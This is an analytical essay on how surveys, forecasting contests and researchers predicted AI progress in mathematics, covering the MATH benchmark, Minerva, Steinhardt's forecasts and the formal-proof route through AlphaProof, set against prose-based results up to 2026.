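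They also expected at least 17 years between AI succeeding at the Putnam and solving a problem of the Millennium type. The actual gap was about ten months. The researchers correctly predicted that contest problems would come first, as most mathematicians would have, but knowing the order was of little use to anyone planning around the dates.

Perhaps respondents ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, since they expected AI to fold laundry early and publish in a top journal late. The surveys didn't collect reasons, so this is a guess, but it fits both the tasks that came sooner than expected and those that came later.

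### How much the answers moved

Between 2016 and 2019 the medians for both mathematical items moved about 18 years closer, but differences between the two surveys could have affected this. Zhang and colleagues asked when a task would be "achieved and made public" rather than "feasible", which should give later dates. But half of the respondents in each survey gave probabilities for three fixed periods. The longest of these was 50 years in 2016 but only 10 in 2019, and the shortest fell from 10 years to one. The shorter periods may have drawn people's attention to the near future.

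The other half received the same form of question in both years, which asked them to name the year when a task would reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. Their median answer for a 50% chance fell from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam and from 50 years to 20 for theorems, so the change of periods can't be the whole explanation. But each median came from only 16 to 22 people, and random variation could still account for much of the fall. Zhang and colleagues applied two significance tests, and the Putnam shift passed one while the theorem shift passed neither. They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, but only two answered each mathematical item both times, too few to tell whether individuals had changed their minds.

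The move from 2022 to 2023 was much smaller, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The forecast dates for the 32 tasks common to both surveys moved one year closer on average. Among respondents who named years, Grace and colleagues found that the date for the Putnam moved about three years closer, with a margin of error that included no change, and that the date for theorems did not move. After seeing language models improve dramatically, however, respondents moved the date for machines that outdo people at everything 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

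Differences of a few years between surveys mean little, because the form of the question changed the answers by more than that. In every survey, people asked for the probability of an event within a fixed period implied later dates than people asked when it would reach a fixed probability, even though the two questions are logically the same. In 2016, respondents who named years typically gave AI a 50% chance at the Putnam within 35 years, while those given fixed periods typically gave it 50% only at 50 years. In 2023, the form of the question doubled the predicted time until machines outdo people at everything, from 17 years to 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

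Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked about occupations instead of tasks. The median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the pooled answers do not accurately predict what will happen.

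### Dates without methods

None of the mathematical items asked how a machine would do the task, so the forecasts can't show directly that AI researchers misjudged the route.

In 2023 the surveys came closest to asking how AI would reach strong mathematics, when Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This is roughly the view of Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", and one might expect a group that held it to be somewhat optimistic about mathematics, though the question was about AI in general and the differences between the five inputs were small.

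There are some indirect clues to whether respondents expected language models to lead to strong mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the forecast for a best-selling novel moved 25 years closer between 2016 and 2019 because of the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. The Putnam forecast moved even more under the same pooling method, but attributing that to the transformer too would be a guess about what respondents were thinking. The 2023 answers point the other way, since respondents who saw language models as the route to research mathematics would have had good reason to bring the theorem date forward after GPT-4. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, many researchers were specifically surprised that year by GPT-4's programming and reasoning, even after using the free version of ChatGPT. Those researchers had probably not been counting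 on a language model to prove theorems.

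## The MATH benchmark forecast of 2021

The surveys collected predicted dates but not predicted methods. Both kinds of prediction exist for the MATH benchmark. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" described which method was expected to fall short, and a few months later one of its coauthors paid forecasters to predict scores on the benchmark.

### The test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each comes with a worked solution and a short final answer. One of the simpler problems, slightly reworded, goes like this:

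> Tom owns one red, one green and one blue marble, plus three yellow marbles that look alike. How many different pairs of marbles can he pick?

One MATH problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from three identical yellow ones and one each of three other colours. There is one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. Someone who treats all six marbles as different gets 15. A harder problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i. The answer is (1 − √2)/2, which nobody is likely to guess.

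Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%). A three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 right (90%) and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. The best language model scored 6.9%.

### Whether larger models would be enough

That model was the largest version of GPT-2, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A version with a fifteenth as many parameters scored 5.4%, which was 1.5 points lower. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in size would add the same number of points, about 1.3 based on those two scores. Getting from 6.9% to 40% would then take 26 tenfold increases, for a total of around 10³⁵ parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time,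 had fewer than 10¹².

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) called it impractical to reach strong mathematical reasoning just by increasing budgets and model size, if scaling trends continued. Larger models were solving most other text-based tests, but not MATH. The paper said that large gains on MATH would likely need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community", and it gave no date for them.

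In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested two other ways of raising the score. They built a collection of about five million mathematics exercises and trained models on it before training them on MATH problems. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters that was trained on the exercises scored 5.4%, slightly more than a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters that wasn't, so the exercises helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. But when they added text from a question-and-answer website about mathematics, the score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%.

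Hendrycks et al. also asked the best model to write out a solution before giving its answer, and its score dropped from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake threw off everything the model wrote after it, and they thought worked solutions might start to help once models made fewer such mistakes.

### The contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group commissioned a contest to forecast AI progress. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. One set of questions asked for the best score on MATH by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The four dates shared a prize pool of $5,000, with more money on the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per person for each date.

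Participants entered a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) reprints the conditions for a valid result. A company or research group had to report the score publicly but didn't have to release the model. The model could write out its working and train on anything except the test problems. These rules left the route to a high score almost entirely open, so narrow criteria can't explain a missed forecast.

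The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% in June 2022, about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They thought the yearly gain would grow from six points in the first year to 21 in the last. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly optimistic. He wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, and he believed he expected faster progress than most machine-learning researchers did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

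On 30 June 2022, the day the first question resolved, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, nearly the level the forecasters had expected for 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

The best published score before Minerva was still 6.9%. If Google had released Minerva one day later, the first question would have resolved at roughly that figure, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their forecast of 21% for the following year would then have been far too low.

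### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva started from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had trained in three sizes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues continued the training on mathematical text, prompted the model with worked examples, and chose the most common answer from many attempts at each problem (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). The table gives the scores on MATH.

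| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Making PaLM 63 times larger added only 7.3 percentage points to its score on MATH. The trend line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew in 2021 implies a score of about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-2 models used to draw the line had trained on MATH's own practice problems, while PaLM was given only four examples. Still, their claim about the effect of size alone held up well.

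Minerva's extra training used 38.5 billion tokens, a little under half from web pages containing mathematics and the rest from scientific papers. Filters had often stripped mathematical notation from earlier collections of web text, so models were trained on the words around an equation without the equation. Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the notation and trained their models in the ordinary way, to predict the next token. The largest model gained 24.8 points on MATH, though it didn't get through the whole collection even once. The smallest Minerva scored 14.1%, beating a PaLM model with about 60 times as many parameters.

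The extra training also increased the gains from model size. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised Minerva's score by 19.5 points and PaLM's by 7.3. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that size had a small effect, but they had measured it on models that had learned little mathematics.

Before each problem, the prompt gave the model four other problems with full worked solutions, and the model wrote its own solution in the same style. Writing out the steps helps because a language model computes each token from the text so far. Once it has written "n = 12", it can use the 12 in its next line. If it had to answer at once, it would need to do the whole calculation before its first word.

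Lewkowycz and colleagues do not report how much the worked steps added on MATH. PaLM got the same four examples as Minerva, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect. Steinhardt found in Google's results for PaLM on other tests that worked steps had added 40 points on school word problems and between 5 and 25 points elsewhere. The gain on MATH was probably smaller for PaLM, since its whole score was 8.8%. It may have been larger for Minerva, which knew enough mathematics to use the steps.

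The largest Minerva model solved each problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and gave the most common final answer. This method, called majority voting, raised its MATH score by 16.7 percentage points. It works because mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common even when most attempts fail. Suppose a model is right on 30% of its attempts and its mistakes are spread evenly over seven wrong answers. The most common answer among 64 attempts is then right more than 95% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

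The vote still failed to pick out many correct solutions. When the middle-sized model made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one reached the right answer for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers were flukes, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model had found the answer by sound reasoning on more than 68% of the problems, compared with the 43.4% it got right by voting.

Some MATH problems are on the web, so Minerva's developers also checked whether it might have memorised the answers. They searched the middle-sized model's training pages for the 100 problems on which its correct attempts agreed most and found none of them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, and its accuracy didn't fall in any consistent way. In a sample of its correct answers, about 8% rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

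### New algorithms or more of the same

Two of the four ingredients, greater size and more mathematical text, extended what already worked. Researchers published the other two, prompting with worked steps and voting among attempts, between late 2021 and early 2022, after the MATH paper came out. Neither changed the neural network or how it learned. Anyone with access to a model could type worked examples into a prompt, and a vote takes a few lines of code.

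The new record was 43 points above the old one. PaLM, which was already very large and used worked steps, scored only two points above the old record. Extra mathematical text added about 25 points and voting about 17. This split depends on the order in which the ingredients are added, because each added more when combined with the others. Voting added only 11 points for the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, for example.

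Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, and partly right that new techniques would be needed. But they wrongly presented the choice as one between bigger models and new algorithms, when most of the gain came from training existing models on better text. Their own experiment had suggested this, since training on 23 gigabytes of exercises had helped as much as a 130-fold increase in model size. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe their data, not any algorithm, as the main novelty of their work.

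Few of the Hypermind forecasters gave reasons, so nobody can say whether they made the same mistake. One participant, Eli Lifland, complained that the contest discouraged people from sharing their thinking because they were competing for a fixed pot of money. A forecaster could have reached 12.7% by extending the trend in model size, assuming a new algorithm would take a few years, or adding a few points to 6.9%.

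### Defences of the forecasters

Steinhardt discussed this in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a talk to researchers on AI and mathematics. One might answer that the progress was unsurprising and the forecasters were bad, perhaps because $20 a question was too little to make them try very hard.

The platform, Hypermind, was also partly to blame. It limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, so participants may have been unable to give a realistic chance to a score like 50%. This must have made some forecasts too narrow. But Lifland, who had a strong forecasting record, said he hadn't reached the limit on the 2022 MATH question. He said he would have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible tool, but thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. His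 *Personal forecasting retrospective* records that he came 70th of 146 forecasters in the contest's 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions, as the crowd also did.

A better defence is that forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate from. In August 2021 the published scores came from a few versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nobody had reported how well a large model did on MATH when it wrote out its steps. That is a good excuse for getting the central estimate wrong, but it was also a reason to spread probability widely, and the crowd put almost none of it above 20%. Scores on other tests had made similar jumps. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced the test to 49% within a year.

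Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast that avoids most of these objections. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their good record and their interest in AI. He asked them to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that let them enter any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 record would be higher. Since a record can't go down, the probability they gave to reaching that score by 2022 must have been at most about 25%, and was presumably far lower.

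Samotsvety had the money, the skill and the freedom to express uncertainty, but still expected progress to be several times slower than it was. The poor pay and the awkward interface can therefore explain only part of the error. Better forecasters would have allowed more for surprises, as Samotsvety did, but the evidence does not suggest they would have predicted such fast progress.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

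Steinhardt then made his own forecast for 30 June 2023. He spent an hour on it with his research group in July 2022, and they approached the question in several ways. He published his reasons, so readers can check his assumptions about the route as well as his number.

Steinhardt based one estimate on the trend in the record score, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Continuing at that pace would take the record to 85%. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace and got 71%.

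Another was a list of improvements that seemed within reach. He thought that replacing voting with a better way to choose among a model's attempts could easily add 8 points and might add 25. He expected about 5 from training on more data, 3 to 5 from better use of worked steps, and 4 from a better-trained model of the same size as PaLM. After allowing for some of these gains not happening, he again got 71%.

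He also estimated the chance that the year would bring no progress on MATH. Labs had been publishing leading language models at about 1.7 a year. If they appear at random, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. For major papers on mathematics, at 1.1 a year, it is 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and new models might not be tried on MATH at all, so he settled on 12%.

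He adjusted his forecast slightly towards the one on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. His median was then 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. Hypermind's forecasters now predicted 64%, up from 21% a year earlier.

The record on the day was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt's forecasts were well calibrated on this question and on a companion one about general knowledge, but two results are weak evidence of calibration. He also had an easier job than the 2021 forecasters, because Minerva had shown what was possible. Knowing this didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. The median of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had gradually risen to 76.3% by the time the question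 closed, and the result fell just below the range that its users thought most likely.

Steinhardt also reviewed the reasons behind his forecast. He estimated that a better-trained model had contributed about 4 points, as he had predicted, and a larger one about 5. He attributed another 8 to a method he hadn't considered, in which OpenAI had the model solve MATH's training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those. The researchers only meant to teach it to put its steps on separate lines, but earlier work had found that this kind of training also improves accuracy.

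This is close to the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Steinhardt had expected worked steps to improve mainly through better use of an already trained model. He overlooked an early, small-scale version of the training that produced reasoning models a year later.

The improvement he had ranked highest also happened. OpenAI trained a second model to judge solutions, and using it instead of a vote added roughly 10 points. That score didn't count because the second model had been trained on data that the rules excluded.

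### The end of the test

In July 2022 Metaculus users expected the record to be 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. By August 2023 GPT-4 had reached 84.3% when it could write and run its own code, though people disagreed about whether that should count, because the competitions the problems came from ban calculators. In 2025 reasoning models passed 97% on a set of 500 MATH problems. The original forecast for that year was 52%, and even the revised forecast of 88% implied an error rate about four times too high.

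By then MATH was no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that current models could solve most questions from the AIME, the competition that supplies MATH's hardest level. Epoch AI's *AI in math* now tracks progress with FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems the group created to test the limits of the best systems.

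## The expectation that machines would work in formal proof

Minerva sometimes reached the right answer on MATH by faulty reasoning, but a proof is valid only if every step is correct. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step proof has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 300-step proof has a 5% chance.

Around 2020 this led some researchers to expect that machines would do serious mathematics in formal proof. A checker such as Lean stops errors from piling up and gives reinforcement learning a reliable score for every attempt. There was a precedent in DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which in 2017 had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. A neural network suggested moves, a search explored the most promising ones, and the results of the games trained the network to suggest better moves. *Generative Language Modeling for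 Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) compared learning to prove theorems with learning Go, since in both a computer can tell success from failure and generate its own training data.

The expectation that machines would work in formal proof is a forecast about the route by which AI would reach strong mathematics. It is unusually easy to test because its supporters described their method in writing and then built it.

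### Szegedy's forecast

In a July 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Google researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within the next decade. He thought the best chance of getting there was to first build a superhuman mathematician through autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and proofs.

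The version that Szegedy (2020) published a year later was a little milder. He expected machines to "rival humans" in the coming years, according to a passage that a student quoted in a mailing-list thread, *Agda and machine learning* (2020). He also wrote that autoformalization could enable a "human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade", in a sentence reproduced in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* The newsletter's author, the number theorist Michael Harris, asked which humans Szegedy meant. Most people can't do research mathematics, and Harris could only suppose that the engine had to equal Fields Medal winners.

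Szegedy saw more clearly than most why the comparison with games might fail. A game player always has an opponent of about the right strength, while a theorem prover faces a fixed list of statements, many of them far too hard. A failed proof attempt gives almost no information about how close it came, whereas every game ends with a result. Go offers at most 361 moves, but a mathematician can use any earlier theorem or invent a new expression. Mathematics also consists of many loosely connected fields, so skill in one may not carry over to another.

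He also doubted that a machine could explore formal mathematics by itself, because it would need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody had one. It might also develop its own web of definitions, which people could neither read nor evaluate. In slides from July 2020, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, he wrote that mathematics can't be done by self-play until somebody solves the problem of interestingness.

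Szegedy proposed using the mathematics that people had already written. Almost none of it was in formal language, and translating it by hand was very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years. The machine would therefore have to learn to translate. Szegedy expected translation and reasoning to help each other, because a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in a written argument, and a better translator supplies more statements to practise on.

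In Szegedy's design, a neural network would look at an image of a page and predict a list of numbers representing the meaning of the corresponding formal statement. A second system would then explore outwards from known theorems until it reached a true, non-trivial statement whose numbers were close to the prediction. That statement would count as the translation, and both systems would train on the match. Szegedy chose this indirect method because he thought translating the page directly into a formal statement would be brittle and unlikely to work.

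### The IMO Grand Challenge

In September 2019, two months after Szegedy's draft, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, announced the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a competition to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (de Moura, 2019).

The organisers set no date and gave no probability, but their proposed rules assumed a method. As the IMO Grand Challenge site describes them:

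- The AI receives each problem already written in Lean and must return a proof in Lean.
- Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge takes over a contestant's solution.
- The AI gets the same 4.5 hours as a contestant for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power and no partial credit.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, and it may not use the internet.

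According to the original page, the formal version would remove the need for human judges. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, objected half-seriously that judges then couldn't say why they trusted a solution or why it deserved a medal.

These were sensible rules for a fair test, and the site calls them preliminary. But they made a general achievement depend on one format. Every AI that reached gold level in prose in 2025 would have failed the first rule, and any system whose owner kept it private would have failed the last.

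### GPT-f and the problems of 2022

Polu and Sutskever at OpenAI built GPT-f, the first language model to make a real contribution to a formal library. It wrote proofs in Metamath, a language with only one kind of step, in which the user names an earlier theorem and says what to substitute for its variables.

Proving that 3 + 2 = 5 shows why a language model might help. One useful theorem is that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but it doesn't specify B. A person tries 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5. Earlier provers were bad at producing expressions that weren't already in the goal, but a language model can generate them as text.

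GPT-f's search works backwards from the theorem, like the Logic Theorist's. The model suggests 32 steps for a goal, the checker rejects the invalid ones, and the new goals produced by the valid steps join a queue. The program then works on the goal reached by the sequence of steps the model rated most probable, and continues until it finds a proof or has tried 128 goals. Later versions also trained the model on its own past searches to predict which goals it would prove.

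The best version of GPT-f proved 56% of a set of theorems kept out of its training, compared with 21% for the previous best system. It also found shorter proofs of 23 theorems in Metamath's library, and the volunteers who maintain the library accepted them. Polu and Sutskever thought a prover could keep improving by training on its own proofs.

One side experiment, however, suggests that informal text helped even a model that wrote only formal steps. When trained only on formal proofs, the model solved 32% of the test problems. It solved 40% if it had first trained on ordinary web text, and 43% if it had also trained on code, mathematics papers and a question-and-answer site. That gain was larger than the gain from the first two rounds of learning from its own proofs, which raised the score from 43% to 47%. Metamath's library had about 38,000 proofs, and there was vastly more mathematics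 in prose.

OpenAI then moved to contest problems and to Lean, where proofs are about ten times shorter than in Metamath. Theorem proving has no opponent for self-play, but Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argued in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that self-play mainly provides a steady supply of problems at the right level. A set of formal statements of varied difficulty might therefore do the same, even without proofs. The system searched for proofs of every statement, trained on those it found, and tried again. Each round enabled it to prove slightly harder statements.

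One test of retraining used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities sorted by difficulty. At the hardest level, the system that kept retraining proved six, while a system that ran more searches instead of retraining proved none.

Polu and colleagues had to write their own practice statements for contest problems, so they translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand. The model eventually proved 100 of them. On miniF2F, a collection of formalized competition problems, it solved 36.6% of the test half when allowed 64 tries at each problem. It also solved two problems adapted from the IMO, though one was a much weaker version of the original. Polu and colleagues reported that the model could seldom link more than two or three non-trivial steps, and they judged it very far from competing with the best students.

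The shortage of formal statements looked like the main obstacle, and a few months later Szegedy helped to reduce it. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to translate competition problems into formal language. The models got 25.3% of them exactly right. Training a prover on machine-translated problems raised its score on miniF2F from 29.6% to 35.2%. Szegedy had expected this kind of direct translation, without page images or lists of numbers, to fail. The difference was that the language models had become larger.

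### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, is a neuro-symbolic system, meaning that it combines a neural network with a hand-built logical engine. It works on school geometry in its own language, not in Lean. The engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram and lists everything that follows. If this doesn't complete the proof, a language model suggests a point or line to add.

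To prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC, a language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle ACD, so the system's deduction engine can conclude that the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal. The developers trained the system on about 100 million synthetic examples, which they made by drawing random diagrams, deducing facts about them and tracing each fact back to the steps needed to prove it. The system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10.

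Geometry suits this approach because it needs few rules and one kind of inspired guess. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presents a second system, AlphaProof, for the rest of the contest. The Decoder describes it as a language model joined to the AlphaZero algorithm, and it comes closer than anything else to the machine that Szegedy and the Grand Challenge had in mind. It works as follows:

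1. A language model translates ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), this produced 80 million statements, about 245,000 times as many as OpenAI had written by hand.
2. For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. Its neural network suggests steps, and Lean checks them.
3. Every success becomes training data, so the network gets better at suggesting steps.
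4. Faced with a problem it can't solve, AlphaProof generates variations on it and trains on those until it can solve the original.

The last step provides a way to turn one hard statement into easier ones, which Polu and colleagues had said was missing. A poor translation in the first step does little harm, because the system only needs statements to practise on, and a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct proof of that statement.

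In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, so that a translation error couldn't spoil the attempt. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the only geometry question. Each solution earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. The Decoder reports that gold started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

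Problem 6 of the exam asks for the smallest number with a certain property. The answer is 2, but a Lean theorem has to state the number before anyone can prove it. According to Gowers, whom Google DeepMind had asked to assess the solutions, AlphaProof generated several hundred candidate statements, eliminated many with simple counterexamples, and worked on a shortlist.

The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants get nine hours in total. So even with the missing point, the result would not have met the Grand Challenge's rules, which also required the system to be open source. Epoch AI's analysts cared little about the hours, since engineers can usually speed up a method once it works. They were more interested in how AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost no contestants managed. The human solutions prove a series of general facts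 about the function in the question, whereas AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly until it had covered every case. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looks like AlphaProof's. AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, where this approach doesn't help.

Just before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI published a post with a forecast for each route. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released a result. For general-purpose language models, it gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that any would solve one of the two hardest or show real creativity. Epoch AI reasoned that reinforcement learning for language models relied on problems with short answers, that the best language models had solved only two of six problems on a comparable American contest that spring, and that AlphaProof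 produced rigorous proofs by design.

Within days, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold by solving five problems each, in prose. Google used a version of its Gemini model, not AlphaProof. The post had identified this risk to its forecast, however, noting that labs were scaling up reinforcement learning and asking whether this would pay off or stall.

### Prose first, Lean afterwards

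Whether formal proof was the route to research mathematics depends on when Lean was used for each result. The table lists the most relevant results from 2024 to 2026.

| Result | Date | How the system found it | Lean's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO silver level | July 2024 | Search in Lean, with a separate geometry engine | Medium of discovery for three of the four solutions |
| IMO gold level | July 2025 | Language models writing prose | None in the solutions |
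| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | A mathematician with Claude | None needed |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | Language-model agents, in 88 hours | Check afterwards, in 17 hours |
| 372 open problems | October 2026 | A language model | Complete formal proofs for 42% |
| Local smoothing conjecture | October 2026 | OpenAI's models | Check the next day |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | A mathematician with Claude | The form in which they published |

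One of the seven, the 2024 silver medal, was clearly worked out in Lean, and it is also the only one not produced by a general-purpose model. The Riemann hypothesis is hard to classify because the published Lean file doesn't show in what form Levent Alpöge and Claude worked out the argument.

OpenAI's October release is the largest body of evidence. About 216 of its 372 results came without a complete Lean proof, so they can't have come from a search inside Lean, which would have produced one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. For the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, the proof came before the formalization, as usual. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and it was in Lean by the following day.

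The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then it never sends two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) describes Alpöge's counterexample, a map that sends three different points to the same place even though its Jacobian determinant, which measures this scaling, is −2 everywhere. Anyone can check this with a computer algebra program. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told the magazine that the result showed language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted. This progress toward Szegedy's forecast came without the formal proofs that were expected to produce it.

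Formalization also improved, but late. In its slides, the Topos Institute (2026) describes amazing progress during 2025, but people still had to check and correct the translations. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalized 26 textbooks, but that the result was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, and experts agreed that it worked. By 9 November, the company could formalize the proof in 30 hours.

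Szegedy expected autoformalization to come first, with human or superhuman problem-solving following "very soon after". He also expected programming agents to grow out of autoformalization. But language models were writing professional software well before they could formalize a long proof. Lean is a programming language, and they probably became good at it largely because they had already become good at code and mathematics.

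Szegedy's forecast of the date has held up much better than his forecast of the route. He gave machines until about 2030 to reach human level in mathematics, and by October 2026 AI systems had at least three results of Fields Medal level, which meets even Harris's demanding reading of "human level". AI researchers in the 2019 survey had forecast 2042 for machines that publish in top journals. Szegedy was also right that a strong system would have to learn from all of human mathematics in natural language, and in his 2020 slides he proposed training large models on all of it, formal and informal. He didn't expect that a model trained this way could do without the formal mathematics.

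### Why the checker wasn't needed first

Language models do make mistakes, but the argument for formal proof treats their error rate as fixed. Suppose again that a model gets 99% of steps right, but that it also rereads its work and catches nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand is then wrong, and the chance that a 100-step proof is sound rises from 37% to 90%. Reasoning models learn to do something like this through reinforcement learning. Feedback on short answers is crude compared with Lean's, but it was enough to teach models to check their work, and they carried this over to proofs.

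Lean's feedback is also less complete than "perfect" suggests. Lean checks whether each step is legal and whether the proof is finished, but not whether a legal step was a good idea, which is most of what a mathematician wants to know about a hard problem. Ideas come from seeing how other arguments work, and nearly all of those arguments are in prose. GPT-f's gains from training on ordinary text were an early sign of this, although the paper reporting them mostly made the case for formal proof.

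Forecasters had a reason at the time to expect little from models that wrote proofs in prose. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told *Nature* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. Anyone who believed that would look for a machine that could generate its own new data, and formal search was the obvious candidate. By the time of the article, mathematicians were seeing signs of original thought in the models' work on a problem of Erdős's.

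### Trust and training

A fair defence of the formal route is that nobody could judge 372 new results without some way of checking them. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14 within four days, though they add that repairs are normal in research mathematics. A complete Lean proof of the right statement rules out such problems. The strongest number-theory result in the release is a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis with a 199-page proof. Its formal statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the function involved and is nine lines long, which a mathematician can read in a few minutes.

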